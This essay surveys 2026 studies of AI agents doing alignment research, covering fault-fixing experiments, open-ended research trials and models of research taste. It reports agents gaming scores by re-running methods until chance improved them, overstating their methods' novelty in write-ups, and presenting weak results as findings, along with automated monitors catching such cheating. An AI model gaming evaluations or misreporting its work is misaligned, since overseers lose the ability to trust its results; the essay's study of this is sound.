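AI agents could add to the research workforce without anyone recruiting or training new people. An agent here is a language model that works for hours or days with tools, reading papers, writing code, training other models and analysing the results. Running another copy takes only computing power. If agents could do everything alignment researchers do, it would hardly matter which researchers were rare. At present they do some of the work very well and some of it badly, so a person's value depends increasingly on the work that agents can't do.

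### Ten problems with a clear score

The best evidence on agents in alignment comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers assigned agents to fix ten known faults in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request because it is disguised).

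For each fault, four agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then searched in parallel for a better method for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got back a score. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code, but couldn't see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

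The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model gave honest answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, which the team combined with a geometric mean. With two tests, a method that closes 80% of one gap and 20% of the other scores 40%, while one that closes 80% and 0% scores nothing. An agent therefore had to improve on every test. In the study's first version, Chen and colleagues report these results:

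| Fault | Share of the gap closed by the best method | Methods proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | 60% | 170 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 162 |
| Hallucination | 40% | 200 |
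| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 221 |

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on another test that the agents didn't know about, so the gains didn't come only from fitting the original tests. Selected methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points.

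For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison was uneven, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and so couldn't improve them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Suppose human and agent ideas were equally good on average and varied equally. The best of 150 would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, while the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, would be only about 1.0. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours. Chen and colleagues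 don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at the leading companies might have done better with more time and stronger incentives.

A funder may not care much about that unfairness, because agents are useful for their ability to make 150 attempts. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

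Human guidance didn't help the agents either. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference. A language model rated the agents' winning methods about as novel as the human ideas, with scores of 39 and 36 for sycophancy and 42 and 41 for power seeking.

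But every agent had read the same survey of human research. When the team removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, although this was only one run. Nearly all the agents' methods for sycophancy (98%) built on an approach that people had published in 2023. The agents didn't need a new human idea, but they relied heavily on existing ones. For problems like these, a new researcher's contribution may have a counterfactual delay of only a few hours, rather than the month between Ada and her rivals.

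People also chose the ten faults and the tests for them. The choice of tests affected the results, because methods that agents developed against a single test didn't carry over to others. The need for a test also limits what agents can work on. Nobody had a test for emergent misalignment before Betley's team noticed it, so agents of this kind would have had nothing to improve.

In a smaller trial, the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent found roughly 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score to 65% on an audit of the ten faults. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. This is some evidence that the main result is not limited to tiny models, though the agent was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%.

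### Research questions without an easy answer

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when there was no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running that model. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

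Both agents' papers got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. Their first hypotheses were similar to those the authors had started with. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial data sets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

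The agents also made poor use of good advice. An AI reviewer that saw only each finished draft rejected every one and raised many of the objections the human graders later made. It listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. The team thinks this could mean that models are better at judging research than at doing it. But since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

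Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders also had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. People had already chosen the questions, so the agents' poor judgment was about what to test, how much evidence was enough and when to start again. Researchers make decisions like these throughout a project, so it is hard to hand the execution to agents and keep only the judgment.

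A second study shows that having a score isn't always enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new training technique. The target was the improvement from SDPO, a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by adapting older methods. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better number, and both overstated how novel and effective their methods were in their write-ups.

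The agents in the Anthropic study had a much easier starting point. Chen's team had deliberately picked small models with a lot of room to improve, and published methods already existed for most of the faults. Epoch's agents started from a strong baseline, had no internet access and had to find something new. Together, the results suggest that agents are good at finding and tuning known methods when a test can rank them, and much weaker when known methods are not enough.

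Epoch's results with newer models suggest that agents lack more than good ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 already knew of SDPO, but neither fully matched the results its inventors got. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results.

Later results from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers roughly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and gave them low scores for novelty. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges that required them to design their own experiments and measures of success.

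Epoch also tested models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models scored 65%. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the strongest public models of November still didn't meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tasks cover much more than research, and scores have been rising quickly, so the current gap is weak evidence of how long it will last.

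### Whether cheap execution makes good judgment more valuable

David Africa of Britain's AI Security Institute, who graded one of the two papers in the Kirgis study, argued in March 2026 that alignment research depends on rare individuals. His *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* divides the research into four kinds of work by how soon AI will take them over.

| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
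|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a clear specification | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Adapting a known technique to a new setting | Improving quickly, with theory behind experiments |
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | Defining deception well enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI help, but no big change within 18 months |
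| Deciding what matters | Setting a research agenda | Probably the last to go |

Africa concludes that funders should stop paying mainly for people who implement other people's ideas and invest heavily in senior researchers with good research taste. Three of the five research agendas he reviewed had not yet found the right questions to ask in precise form, so faster experiments wouldn't have solved their main problem. His evidence is weakest for the third and fourth kinds of work. He knew of no good test of whether models can make a vague concern precise, and his main reason for thinking they can't set agendas is that nobody had claimed they could.

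Faster execution would favour people with taste. Suppose a researcher spends 20 days choosing and framing a question and 80 days answering it. If agents cut the 80 days to eight, the researcher can finish about three and a half times as many projects a year. Someone whose questions are twice as valuable as a colleague's is still twice as productive, but the gap between them in useful results per year is about three and a half times as large. The share of the researcher's time spent choosing and framing questions also rises from 20% to 71%.

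Faster execution can also make taste less valuable. Suppose one in five of an expert's ideas works, but only one in 20 of a beginner's. If each idea takes a month to test, the expert will need five months on average and the beginner 20. If agents can test 20 ideas a day, the expert will usually finish on the first day and the beginner within two. The beginner then doesn't need to know in advance which ideas are good, as long as the tests reliably show which one worked.

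This is close to what happened in the Anthropic study, where 150 scored attempts did better than a few carefully chosen ones. It can't happen in the same way when success is hard to recognise, because somebody still has to judge the 20 results. On Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, even the best model was worse than people at judging research proposals. Better automatic judges would therefore reduce the need for rare people even if agents' own ideas didn't improve.

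Copied agents may also add less variety than the same number of people. Although the agents in the Anthropic study could try anything, 95% of their methods for power seeking used the same broad kind of training. In the production function, more copies raise L, but λ could be low if they keep having the same ideas. When the team accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel, the winning method generalised much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy, so requiring novelty isn't a reliable substitute for knowing which unusual idea to try.

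One interpretability researcher's estimates show how much the gains can depend on the stage of a project. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, the researcher expected better tools for existing agents to make the work three to five times faster, mainly because agents could run and analyse quick experiments on toy models. Two months later, the project had moved to real models, where runs took longer and results were harder to interpret, and the researcher lowered the estimate to 1.5–2 times.

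AI companies already report delegating much of the labour and many decisions to AI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. But one early decision can determine what the next 99 are about, so the percentage doesn't measure how much people matter. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the kind of research an agent did changed with the one or two sentences that set its research area.

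### How much better the best researchers are at choosing experiments

Forecasters who model the automation of AI research need a number for how much research taste varies. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, put the gap between a company's median and best researchers at about three times. A later model by the same group uses 3.7 times for someone three standard deviations above the median:

value of a researcher's choices = 3.7^(z/3)

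Here z is the number of standard deviations above the median. A researcher one standard deviation above the median makes choices about 1.5 times as valuable as the median researcher's. This is very close to the figure for Sinatra's physicists, among whom someone one standard deviation above average had about 1.6 times the typical Q. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though Q may reflect more than taste.

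There is little other evidence for the estimate. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) warns that data support only some of the model's numbers and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters cite a survey of 12 people for the shape of the curve, but advise treating it with great caution. The survey suggested that each standard deviation multiplies taste by about the same factor near the top of the human range as lower down. It can't show whether this continues beyond that range, where the formula would make an AI nine standard deviations above the median 50 times as good at choosing. The full model includes limits that slow this growth.

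The model averages taste across a company's researchers, and this matters more than whether the right number is 3 or 3.7. Suppose a company has 997 researchers with median taste and three whose choices are 3.7 times as valuable. Replacing those three with median researchers would lower the average by less than 1%. But if the three choose the experiments that all 1,000 people run, replacing them would lower the value of the company's research by 73%. A reader of the model raised this objection, and one of its developers replied that they had wanted to change the averaging but ran out of time.

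*LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* notes that little earlier work had tried to measure how much AI research would speed up if research taste improved. It tests how well models predict which papers will gain citations fastest, a measure that would probably undervalue a question like Ben's.

A small difference in ability can produce a very large difference in pay. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher and over $30 million for a superstar, more than 600 times as much, but calls vast differences in ability the naive explanation. Someone who directs $1 billion of computing power and makes it 3% more useful adds $30 million of value, without being anywhere near 600 times as good as other people. As agents let each senior researcher direct more work, small differences in judgment could become very valuable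 in the same way.

### Who checks the work and who learns to lead it

Agents also create work for people. Chen's team produced 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper. One person spending half an hour on each would need 20 full-time weeks. Automated monitors did most of the checking and found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, usually an agent re-running the same method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves because the agents' write-ups were misleading. Where checking needs an expert, the number of experts may limit how many agents a field can use, much as the number of mentors limits how many juniors it can train.

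In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis's team suggests that computing power and the need to collect real-world data could limit research even after agents gain creativity and judgment. Adding agents also doesn't help a group that lacks access to a company's unreleased model.

Beginners are the most exposed, because they often learn by doing work that agents now do cheaply. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July 2026 that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. An employer can save money that way, but interns also become senior researchers. In the earlier model of mentoring, 100 mentors with three juniors each became 800 mentors after 12 years. If agents lead each mentor to take half as many juniors, and the same share of juniors become mentors, the field will have about 340 mentors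 after the same period.

That loss would be serious if people still have to set research directions in the late 2030s. Africa was willing to forecast only 18 months ahead, and thought that models might develop research taste quite suddenly. If the field cuts training now, it will depend on agents learning to lead research before its present leaders retire. But beginners can use agents too, and someone who can test ten questions a month instead of one may find out much sooner which were worth asking.
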